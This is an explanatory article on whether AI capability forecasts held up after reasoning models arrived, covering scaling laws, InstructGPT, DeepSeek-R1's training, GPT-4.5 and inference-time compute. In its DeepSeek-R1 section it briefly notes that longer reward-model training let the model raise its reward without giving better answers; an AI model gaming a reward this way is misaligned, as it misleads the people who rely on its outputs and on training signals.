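# Do forecasts of AI capability survive new training methods? Predictions made before reasoning models, and what followed

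## What is being forecast, and what changed in how AI is trained

A capability forecast is a dated, checkable prediction of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. It may be a predicted score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) or the predicted length of a job that a system will finish without help. Most recent forecasts concern large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time and underlie ChatGPT and its rivals.

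Since 2019 developers have changed their main way of improving these models more than once. They first trained larger models on more text, then trained the models to follow requests, and since September 2024 have trained them to reason at length before answering. A change in the main source of gains is a paradigm shift, and it casts doubt on earlier forecasts because they extend the record of one method, while the eventual results owe much to another. By December 2026 enough target dates have passed to examine whether the forecasts hold up anyway.

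Many statements about the future are too vague to test. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the GPT-2 model, said "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data" (compute is the amount of computation). This was correct, but it named no score or date, so almost any improvement would have confirmed it.

The event being forecast matters as much as the date. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three events that forecasters often treat as one: a system with some ability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it; people use it in products and workplaces; and the economy or society measurably changes. A capability forecast is about the first. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they review, the median date for machines that outperform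 people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

### The main kinds of forecast

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their errors and use it to predict the error of a larger model before anyone builds it. In the usual form, each doubling of compute cuts the error by the same fraction. A capability forecast also requires guessing how much compute developers will use by a given date and what a model with the predicted error will be able to do.

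In trend extrapolation, the forecaster instead plots scores or task lengths against release dates and extends the line, without asking what produced the gains. The slope already reflects whatever developers did in the past, including any change of method. Sarma and colleagues count the reliance on observed data as a strength, but warn that the method assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

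Expert judgement covers surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments and platforms such as Metaculus, which pool the predictions of many volunteers. People can consider things that aren't in any curve, such as a promising experiment. They also give quite different answers when the same question is worded differently.

A timeline model combines several estimates to produce a date. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020, which compared projected compute with estimates of the human brain's computation. Its median date for human-level AI was around 2050. Readers can inspect the model's assumptions, but a modest change to one of them can move the date by decades. A written scenario describes how events might unfold. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a path from the models of that time to AI that automates AI research.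 Such a scenario makes many linked claims, which readers can check one at a time.

### Three shifts in training

The first method was pretraining, in which a developer trains a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. It had some ability to answer questions and summarise passages, although nobody had trained it for either. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which was built in much the same way but had 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives it.

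A 13-billion-parameter version solved about half of two-digit addition problems, while the full model solved all of them. Average performance across 42 benchmarks rose much more steadily with size. A forecaster working from the smaller models in 2020 could therefore have predicted the average fairly well but been badly wrong about arithmetic.

Instruction tuning changed what people could get out of a pretrained model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (March 2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked alternative responses, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to make the first model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

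The contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the tuning at first lowered scores on several public benchmarks, until the team mixed some pretraining back in. Anyone tracking only those benchmarks would have mostly missed the improvement.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) reported more than a million users less than a week later. OpenAI (2022) had used the InstructGPT method with conversations added to the training data. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that people liked. To explain why the chatbot sometimes gave confident wrong answers, the company wrote that during this stage "there's currently no source of truth".

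Training for reasoning models added a check on whether answers were correct, at least for problems with checkable answers. OpenAI released one such model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared the new models with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, o1-preview solved about 45%, and the full o1, which customers could not yet use, solved 74%.

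ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 20, 2024) reported results for the successor, o3, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test how well a system adapts to new tasks. OpenAI's general models had gone from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times the compute. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version from the one tested.

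In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and explained how it had trained the model. OpenAI had described its own training only in outline.

### How a reasoning model learns and answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a test version called R1-Zero. Their procedure ran as follows.

1. They took a model that had finished pretraining, and gave it a template that asks for the reasoning first and the answer after it, each between markers.
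2. For each question the model wrote 16 separate responses.
3. A program checked each one. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known solution, and for code it ran a set of tests. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did correct use of the markers. The program did not grade the reasoning itself.
4. The program then scored each response against the others in its group. If response $i$ earned reward $r_i$, its advantage was

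$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

5. The training algorithm adjusted the model to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It capped the size of each adjustment and penalised drift away from a reference copy of the model. Then it moved on to new questions, 32 per step, for 10,400 steps.

Ignoring the formatting reward, if 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and a correct response gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the model can solve some of the time, which is one reason it works on top of a good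 pretrained model.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands, and it checked earlier steps and changed approach more often. Nobody had trained it on examples of this behaviour. When the team doubled the maximum response length late in the run, length and accuracy both jumped.

R1-Zero's answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so for the finished R1 the team added example conversations, further imitation training and a second round of reinforcement learning. For general requests, where no program can check the answer, that round used reward models like InstructGPT's. The team used them only for the last 400 steps, because with longer training the model could find ways to raise the reward without giving better answers. Guo and colleagues reported no great improvement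 on software engineering, where slow tests had limited reinforcement learning. The new method thus raised some abilities much more than others, so a forecast could hold in one field and fail in another.

A reasoning model also uses more computation when it answers. Every token takes another pass through the model, so a response of 10,000 tokens takes very roughly a hundred times as much computation as one of 100. R1 writes more on hard problems and less on easy ones, though it still writes more than it needs to on some easy ones. A developer can use even more computation by having the model attempt a problem many times. In OpenAI's test, o1 scored 74% on the AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when its most common answer from 64 attempts counted, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts.

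One model now has several scores, depending on how many attempts it gets, so a forecast that doesn't specify a budget is hard to evaluate. Someone who had predicted 80% on the AIME for September 2024 would have been wrong if the model got one attempt per problem and right if it got 64. ARC Prize began requiring a cost next to each score after testing o3, whose two results came from 6 attempts per puzzle, at an estimated $26, and 1,024 attempts, at an estimated $4,560.

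### Why September 2024 is a blurred boundary

Almost none of the ingredients of reasoning models were new in September 2024. InstructGPT had used reinforcement learning two years earlier. Researchers had known since 2022 that a model does better on hard questions if the prompt asks it to think step by step. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, o1 applied this step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought, both in training and in answering.

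*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists three changes that happened within the same few months: greater inference-time compute (the computation spent on an answer), heavier use of reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. Epoch calls its split between reasoning and other models "not a perfectly clean dichotomy". Reasoning models also differ in what they show users. R1 displays its reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's and showed a summary. Most of Epoch's measures indicate that scores rose faster after 2024, but the timing alone is not enough to tell which of these changes was responsible.

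The timing doesn't fit perfectly either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change of pace to April 2024 on Epoch's own index and to October 2024 on a measure of task length. April is five months before the release of o1-preview. These dates are uncertain estimates, so reasoning models could still be the cause, but other causes are also possible.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes reasoning training as a second stage that follows pretraining, and Guo and colleagues believe that the pretrained model already held much of the potential that their training brought out. The change from earlier methods is clearer in how much compute the gains required. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 improved on GPT-4o without a lot more training compute, so a forecaster who tracked only training compute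 would have had no reason to expect the improvement.

September 12, 2024 is still the best dividing line for scoring forecasts, because from that day anyone could try a reasoning model. Forecasts from the few months before it deserve a little caution, since some forecasters may have known that reasoning models were coming.

### What it means for a forecast to survive

A paradigm shift tests a forecast only if the shift happens after the forecast is published and before its target date. The forecast survives if its prediction is still close to what happened. There are five ways to check this, and they can give different results.

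- Was the level right? Take the target date and compare the predicted value with the actual one. For quantities that grow exponentially the ratio between the two means more than the difference.
- Was the date right? Take a threshold, such as 90% on a benchmark, and compare the predicted day of crossing it with the actual day. It has to be clear whether an unreleased model counts: o1 and o3 both had published scores before customers could use them.
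- Was the rate of growth right? Compare the predicted slope, or doubling time, with the one after the forecast. Two points can agree while the path between them differs.
- Did the outcome fall within the stated uncertainty? Of many 80% intervals, about 80% should contain the result. A single very wide interval passes easily and says little.
- Was the predicted cause the real one? A forecaster who expected larger pretraining runs to deliver a score, and saw reasoning training deliver it, was right about the number and wrong about the world.

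The rate of progress converts a forecast's error in level into an error in date. If scores climb 30 points a year, a forecast that is 15 points too low is also six months too late. When progress is fast, a large error in level can therefore be a small error in date, and people who quote only one of them can make the same forecast look good or bad.

A forecast whose numbers prove correct gives less reason to trust its later predictions if it named the wrong cause. A plain trend line names no cause, so it cannot make this error, but it also gives its user no hint of when to stop extending it.

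The tests can give different results for the same forecast, as an invented example shows. In January 2024, the best AI system can complete tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes. A forecaster predicts that this length will double every six months because of larger pretraining runs, with an 80% interval from two-thirds to one and a half times each predicted length. The length doubles only once during 2024. Then reasoning training arrives, and from January 2025 the length doubles every four months.

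| January | Forecast (minutes) | 80% interval | Outcome (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | 11–24 | 8 |
| 2026 | 64 | 43–96 | 64 |
| 2027 | 256 | 171–384 | 512 |

In January 2025 the forecast looks much too high. A year later its level is exactly right, the outcome is in the middle of the interval, and the system has passed the one-hour mark within days of the predicted date. But the forecast assumes a doubling every six months when the actual doubling time is four, and it is also wrong about the cause. By January 2027 the forecast is half the actual level, and the outcome is outside the interval. Someone who checked only in January 2026 would have called the forecast a success and kept expecting eight-hour tasks in June 2027, six months after they arrived.

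## Scaling laws: what predictions from training compute got right and missed

Scaling laws give the most exact predictions in AI forecasting, but they predict a model's loss, which is useful to few people outside AI companies. The loss measures how badly a model guesses the next token. If the model gave a probability of $p$ to the token that came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, and researchers average this over a large sample of text. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

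Scaling laws have predicted loss from training compute very well, in the best-known case across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. A capability forecast must also predict skill from loss, which is much less reliable. A new training method can also raise skill in ways the formulas don't include.

### From compute to loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When only one resource was in short supply, the loss followed a power law in that resource:

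$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095},\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ is training compute, assuming the developer divides it well between model size and data. The constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ depend on details such as how text is split into tokens, and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter for a forecast, and they are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%.

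A single formula covers the case where both size and data are limited:

$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

with $\alpha_N=0.076$ and $\alpha_D=0.095$. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on size, with $N$ growing as $C^{0.73}$ and $D$ as $C^{0.27}$. With ten times the compute, a developer would build a model over five times as large but give it less than twice as much text. Developers mostly did this, and trained one huge model after another on about 300 billion tokens.

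This advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind and fitted a different formula:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by limited model size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by limited training data. They found that the best use of extra compute is to increase model size and data in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each.

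The DeepMind researchers traced their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to a model smaller as training goes on. A model does best if the schedule ends when its training data does. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through training were worse than shorter runs with matching schedules would have achieved. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's, and the scaling relationship bends slightly as models grow.

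DeepMind then tested the new rule with Chinchilla, a model trained with the same compute as the company's earlier Gopher but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-like multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

The constants in DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling formula also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and its published constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gave about 20, which matched DeepMind's two other methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. DeepMind had also reported one key exponent as between 0.454 and 0.455,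 a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. A forecaster who relied on that interval would have been far too confident.

With the corrected constants ($E=1.817$, $A=482$, $B=2085$, $\alpha=0.348$, $\beta=0.366$), the formula shows why the smaller model won:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
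| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The mistake in the 2020 law made forecasts based on it too low, because developers could get more out of the same compute than the law predicted. Forecasts of MMLU scores made without any formula were also too low. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. DeepMind beat that score in March 2022 with Chinchilla, changing only how it divided its compute budget.

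The most impressive prediction of loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company trained a series of small models by GPT-4's method, none with more than one ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

where $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes and $b$ is negative. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The final loss, measured on a collection of OpenAI's own code that wasn't in the training data, was almost exactly on the curve. This is one success, reported by the company that made the prediction, and OpenAI gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can't redo the fit. Still, extrapolating by a factor of 10,000 and hitting the target is rare in any field.

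The success depended on keeping the training method the same. Researchers usually fit these laws with the architecture and training data fixed, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out, and the fitted numbers can change when either does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a scaling law "a local empirical model" for this reason. OpenAI knew how it would train GPT-4, but someone forecasting models three years ahead doesn't know what training methods developers will use.

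### From loss to skill

Chinchilla's predicted loss was only about 1% lower than Gopher's, but its MMLU score was 7.6 points higher. The formula that predicts loss gives no way to convert it into an MMLU score.

Test scores are hard to predict partly because most tests give no credit for nearly right answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one wrong step ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 95% per step it solves 60%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Steady improvement on each step can look like a sudden new ability on the test, much as GPT-3's arithmetic did.

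*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identified a forecasting problem specific to multiple-choice tests. The score depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one. If training raises the right option from 30% to 40% but raises one wrong option from 25% to 45%, the model is better at predicting the correct text but now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option will change.

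OpenAI partly avoided these problems when it predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest exercises, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and worked with the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that produce working code:

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))]=\alpha C^{-k}$$

The average is over a set $P$ of exercises that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. Because of the logarithm, an improvement in pass rate from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, so small models provide useful data even when they rarely solve an exercise. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance very accurately on the third-easiest group of exercises and nearly as well on most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest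 group.

The method can't predict performance on exercises that small models never solve, which are usually the ones people want forecasts for. The report acknowledges that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". Its example is a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which several models had got worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen measured the errors in forecasts made from public data alone. He collected the scores of models of eleven architectures, covering five orders of magnitude in compute, and fitted curves to the scores of the weaker models to predict those of models with about ten times as much compute. His predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, were off by a mean of 6 percentage points, while predictions for individual tasks were typically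 off by 18. As with GPT-3, the average was easier to predict than individual abilities, because errors on different tasks partly cancel.

Compute is also an awkward yardstick because some developers get more out of it than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, put a measure of general skill between compute and the score:

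$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f,\qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m)\approx\beta^{\top}S_m+\alpha$$

$S_m$ is a short list of skill scores for model $m$, and $C_m$ is its training compute. The numbers $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently the model's family $f$ (for example, all sizes of Meta's Llama 2) turns compute into skill. $E_m$ is the model's error rate on the task being predicted. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ straightens an S-shaped curve into a line, and $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are fitted weights.

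The skill scores came from ordinary benchmarks. Across 77 models in 21 families, a single underlying factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark results, and three factors for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones on tasks that other researchers had called unpredictable, such as three-digit subtraction. Their predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. They also used curves fitted to weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row.

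That last result is less of a forecast than it sounds, because the calculation requires GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which are available only after GPT-4 has been built. It shows that skill at agent tasks correlates with other skills, especially programming. The evidence is also thin, since the only held-out models were GPT-4 on one agent benchmark, and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on the other.

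Ruan and colleagues registered their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up against 20 newer models collected by September 1. OpenAI released o1-preview eleven days later, so the test ended just before reasoning models appeared. The researchers had also used weak models to predict how much a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning would help stronger ones. This required trying the same prompts on the weak models. None of those models had gone through reasoning training, so they couldn't be used to predict its effects in the same way.

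The framework can represent reasoning models as a family with unusually high efficiency $\theta_f$ or a head start $\nu_f$. The relationship between general skill and a particular task may well still hold for them. But the framework can't predict the efficiency of a family that doesn't exist yet.

Forecasts can use a model's release date instead of its training compute. In February 2025, a group of forecasters tested six methods on past data and chose one that did about as well as any and needed only public information. It fits a straight line from release date to Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer a model's answers to those of other chatbots, and then an S-shaped curve from Elo rating to benchmark score. The forecasters applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in software projects that a system must fix by changing the code. They predicted that by the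 start of 2026 the best systems would solve 87% and models with little engineering around them would solve 54%. They warned that the forecast might be too low because it did not account for recent advances in inference-time compute.

The forecast was slightly too high for the best systems. The top published score at the turn of the year was about 81%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast for simple setups was much too low, as the best models passed 70% with a very basic set of tools. The forecasters had feared that omitting inference-time compute would make their predictions too low. That did not happen for the best systems, but the omission may help to explain the low forecast for simple setups, because newer models could plan and check their own work and needed less software to do it for them. The forecast is only a partial test of whether such forecasting methods survive a paradigm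 shift, since o1 was already on sale when it was made.

### The first test: instruction tuning

The InstructGPT results had already shown how much a compute law can leave out. People preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

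The reinforcement learning stage for the large model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's pretraining. (A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second.) According to the Kaplan formula, adding that much compute should lower the loss by less than 0.1%. Ouyang and colleagues judged that the tuning had made the model more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would have.

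This is a failure of any forecast that treats loss as a stand-in for usefulness. The scaling law itself still holds, because it predicts how well a model guesses text, and Ouyang and colleagues had changed what they trained the model to write. A forecast of exam results would have been much less affected. GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams was about the same before and after OpenAI trained it on human feedback. Reasoning training, by contrast, raised test scores.

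### GPT-4.5 and the claims of a wall

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the newest and largest models at leading AI companies were improving less than their developers had hoped. Commentators concluded that scaling had hit a wall.

The scaling laws alone gave reason to expect some disappointment. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes about 50 times as much compute, and each further halving multiplies the compute by about 50 again. A company can therefore find the next step too expensive even when the loss is exactly where the formula predicts, and it was impossible to tell from the news reports whether this had happened or the law had broken down.

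Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor replied in the essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024) that it was too early to declare scaling over. They noted that people in the industry had quickly switched from one confident story to its opposite, and advised readers not to give much weight to either. They accepted that inference-time compute was bringing real gains, but expected these to be largest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding.

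OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. It was the company's largest release to that point and didn't reason at length before answering, so it is the nearest thing to a public test of what more pretraining could still do. The table gives scores on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

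| Model | Released | Reasoning model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |

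GPT-4.5 scored almost 9 points higher than the first GPT-4o, which is hard to reconcile with a wall. The best score among models without long reasoning barely moved between March 2023 and February 2024, then rose by 11 points in the year that ended with GPT-4.5. Larger pretraining runs can't explain all of that gain, since developers were also improving their data and tuning. But these models were certainly still improving when the claims of a wall appeared.

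Outsiders can't determine whether GPT-4.5's loss followed the expected curve, because OpenAI published neither the loss nor the training compute. There is no public evidence that the pretraining laws failed, but they no longer described the best available model. o1 scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5, their intervals don't overlap, and o1 had come out ten weeks earlier. A forecaster who predicted GPT-4.5's score perfectly, but assumed that the largest pretrained model would also be the most capable, would have underestimated the best score and expected it too late.

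DeepSeek's models give a cleaner comparison because R1 and V3 started from the same pretrained model. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, about three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. To predict that gain from compute, a forecaster would have needed a formula that also included the computation spent on each answer, and an estimate of how much training compute this could replace.

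## Experiments on thinking time: was the shift foreseeable?

Before OpenAI released o1-preview, researchers had published several estimates of how much additional compute per answer would make up for a smaller training run. The earliest, from 2021, was based on a board game, and the latest appeared the month before the release. All of them indicated that the substitution was possible. In most cases, matching a tenfold increase in training compute took between ten and a hundred times as much inference-time compute. None of the estimates included a prediction of when developers would make this substitution.

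### Trading training for thinking

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself, to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and a tree search to explore what might follow from them. A bigger tree requires more computation per move.

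Jones trained every version with a search tree of 64 nodes, then varied the size from 1 to 512 nodes in test matches on a 9×9 board. Strength rose smoothly with tree size before levelling off. A network with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the compute per move to play equally well. Jones had thought of search during play as needing much less compute than training, and it surprised him that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that training has to improve play in every position that might come up, while a search only has to deal with the one on the board.

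The training took only about 500 hours on ordinary graphics cards. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later used Jones's data to show that a more flexible formula could accurately extrapolate playing strength to larger search budgets. But Hex has exact rules and a clear winner, and in 2021 it was far from obvious that the result would carry over to language.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI looked for the same trade-off in language models in July 2023. They gathered published results on five techniques, including tree search, step-by-step prompting, and generating many answers to choose from. Their rule of thumb was that each technique cuts the compute needed for either training or inference about tenfold, while raising the other somewhat more than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* used this rule to conclude that developers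 should spend similar amounts of compute on the two.

Villalobos and Atkinson expected extra inference to replace much more training compute when a computer can easily check answers, as with formal proofs or programs that come with tests. For these tasks, they thought a millionfold increase in inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. For other tasks, they thought extra inference could sometimes let a model match one trained with 100 times the compute, which is roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

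Their commercial forecast was worse. Inference is the main cost for a company with millions of users, so they expected companies to offer the public models that use little computation per answer, and to keep the stronger, slower versions for internal use or a few customers. But fourteen months later, OpenAI put a slow model on general sale.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted improvements of this kind into a single unit. Suppose a model with training compute $C$ scores $p$ on a test, and some technique raises its score to $p^*$. Let $C'$ be the training compute that a model without the technique would need to score $p^*$. The compute-equivalent gain is then

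$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

One of their cases is step-by-step prompting on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Google had trained its PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same 780 billion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, training the smaller model took $6\times(62\times10^{9})\times(780\times10^{9})\approx2.9\times10^{23}$ operations, and training the larger one took about $2.5\times10^{24}$. Prompting the smaller model to write out its reasoning raised its score by more than switching to the larger model did, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by at least $2.5\times10^{24}/2.9\times10^{23}$, or about 9.

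Reasoning made the smaller model's answers up to ten times as long. But the larger model does almost nine times as much computation per token, so the two use about the same amount of compute per answer. Training the smaller model instead saves the developer almost nine-tenths of the training compute.

The table compares Jones's result with three cases from Davidson and colleagues. The last column shows how much inference would replace a tenfold increase in training if the exchange rate between the two stayed constant as the amounts grew.

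| Technique | Task | Increase in inference | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference to replace 10× training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Hex | 15× | 10 | 15× |
| Step-by-step prompting | School mathematics | up to 10× | about 9 | about 11× |
| 100 attempts, with a trained model choosing one | School mathematics | 200× | over 26 | under 42× |
| A million attempts instead of a thousand | Programming contests | 1,000× | over 100 | under 32× |

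These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their numbers mostly from the papers that introduced each technique, and the researchers who wrote those papers may have picked tests on which it did well. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models. The measure also becomes very large when extra training hardly helps on a test. One estimate was 1.2 million, for a model that was tuned on scientific papers and took a majority vote over its answers, and they thought some of their estimates of this kind were implausibly high.

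They predicted that cheap improvements after pretraining would keep coming. They didn't know how the gains would change in larger models, or how large the gains would be when several techniques were combined. A forecaster in 2023 would have needed to know both to estimate the next generation's capabilities numerically.

### A direct comparison in August 2024

Snell, Lee and colleagues ran the comparison themselves in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. The model could use extra computation to revise its answer repeatedly, or to write many partial solutions while a second model scored each step to guide the search. They had to train the model specially for this, because even strong models of the time were bad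 at correcting themselves when asked.

The researchers sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. Revision worked best on easy problems, where the first attempt was usually on the right track. Harder problems often needed some fresh attempts too. By choosing the mix of revisions and fresh attempts for each level, the researchers matched the accuracy of picking the best of many attempts while using as little as a quarter of the computation. They did not count the computation needed to measure difficulty, which would be large in practice.

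The main test set the small model, thinking for longer, against one about 14 times larger that answered straight away. Both had the same total compute. Training on $D_{\text{pre}}$ tokens takes $6ND_{\text{pre}}$ operations, as before, and generating $D_{\text{inf}}$ tokens over the model's working life takes about $2ND_{\text{inf}}$. A model $M$ times larger multiplies both by $M$. The small model can therefore use the same total if it multiplies its inference by

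$$k=M+3\,\frac{D_{\text{pre}}}{D_{\text{inf}}}\,(M-1)$$

With $M=14$, a model that will generate 0.16 tokens for every token of training can spend about 258 times as much computation on each answer. A model that will generate 22 tokens per training token, as a popular product might, can spend only about 16 times as much. Thinking for longer generally worked better on easy and medium problems, and when the model had few answers to write, while using the larger model generally worked better on the hardest problems and when there were many answers to write.

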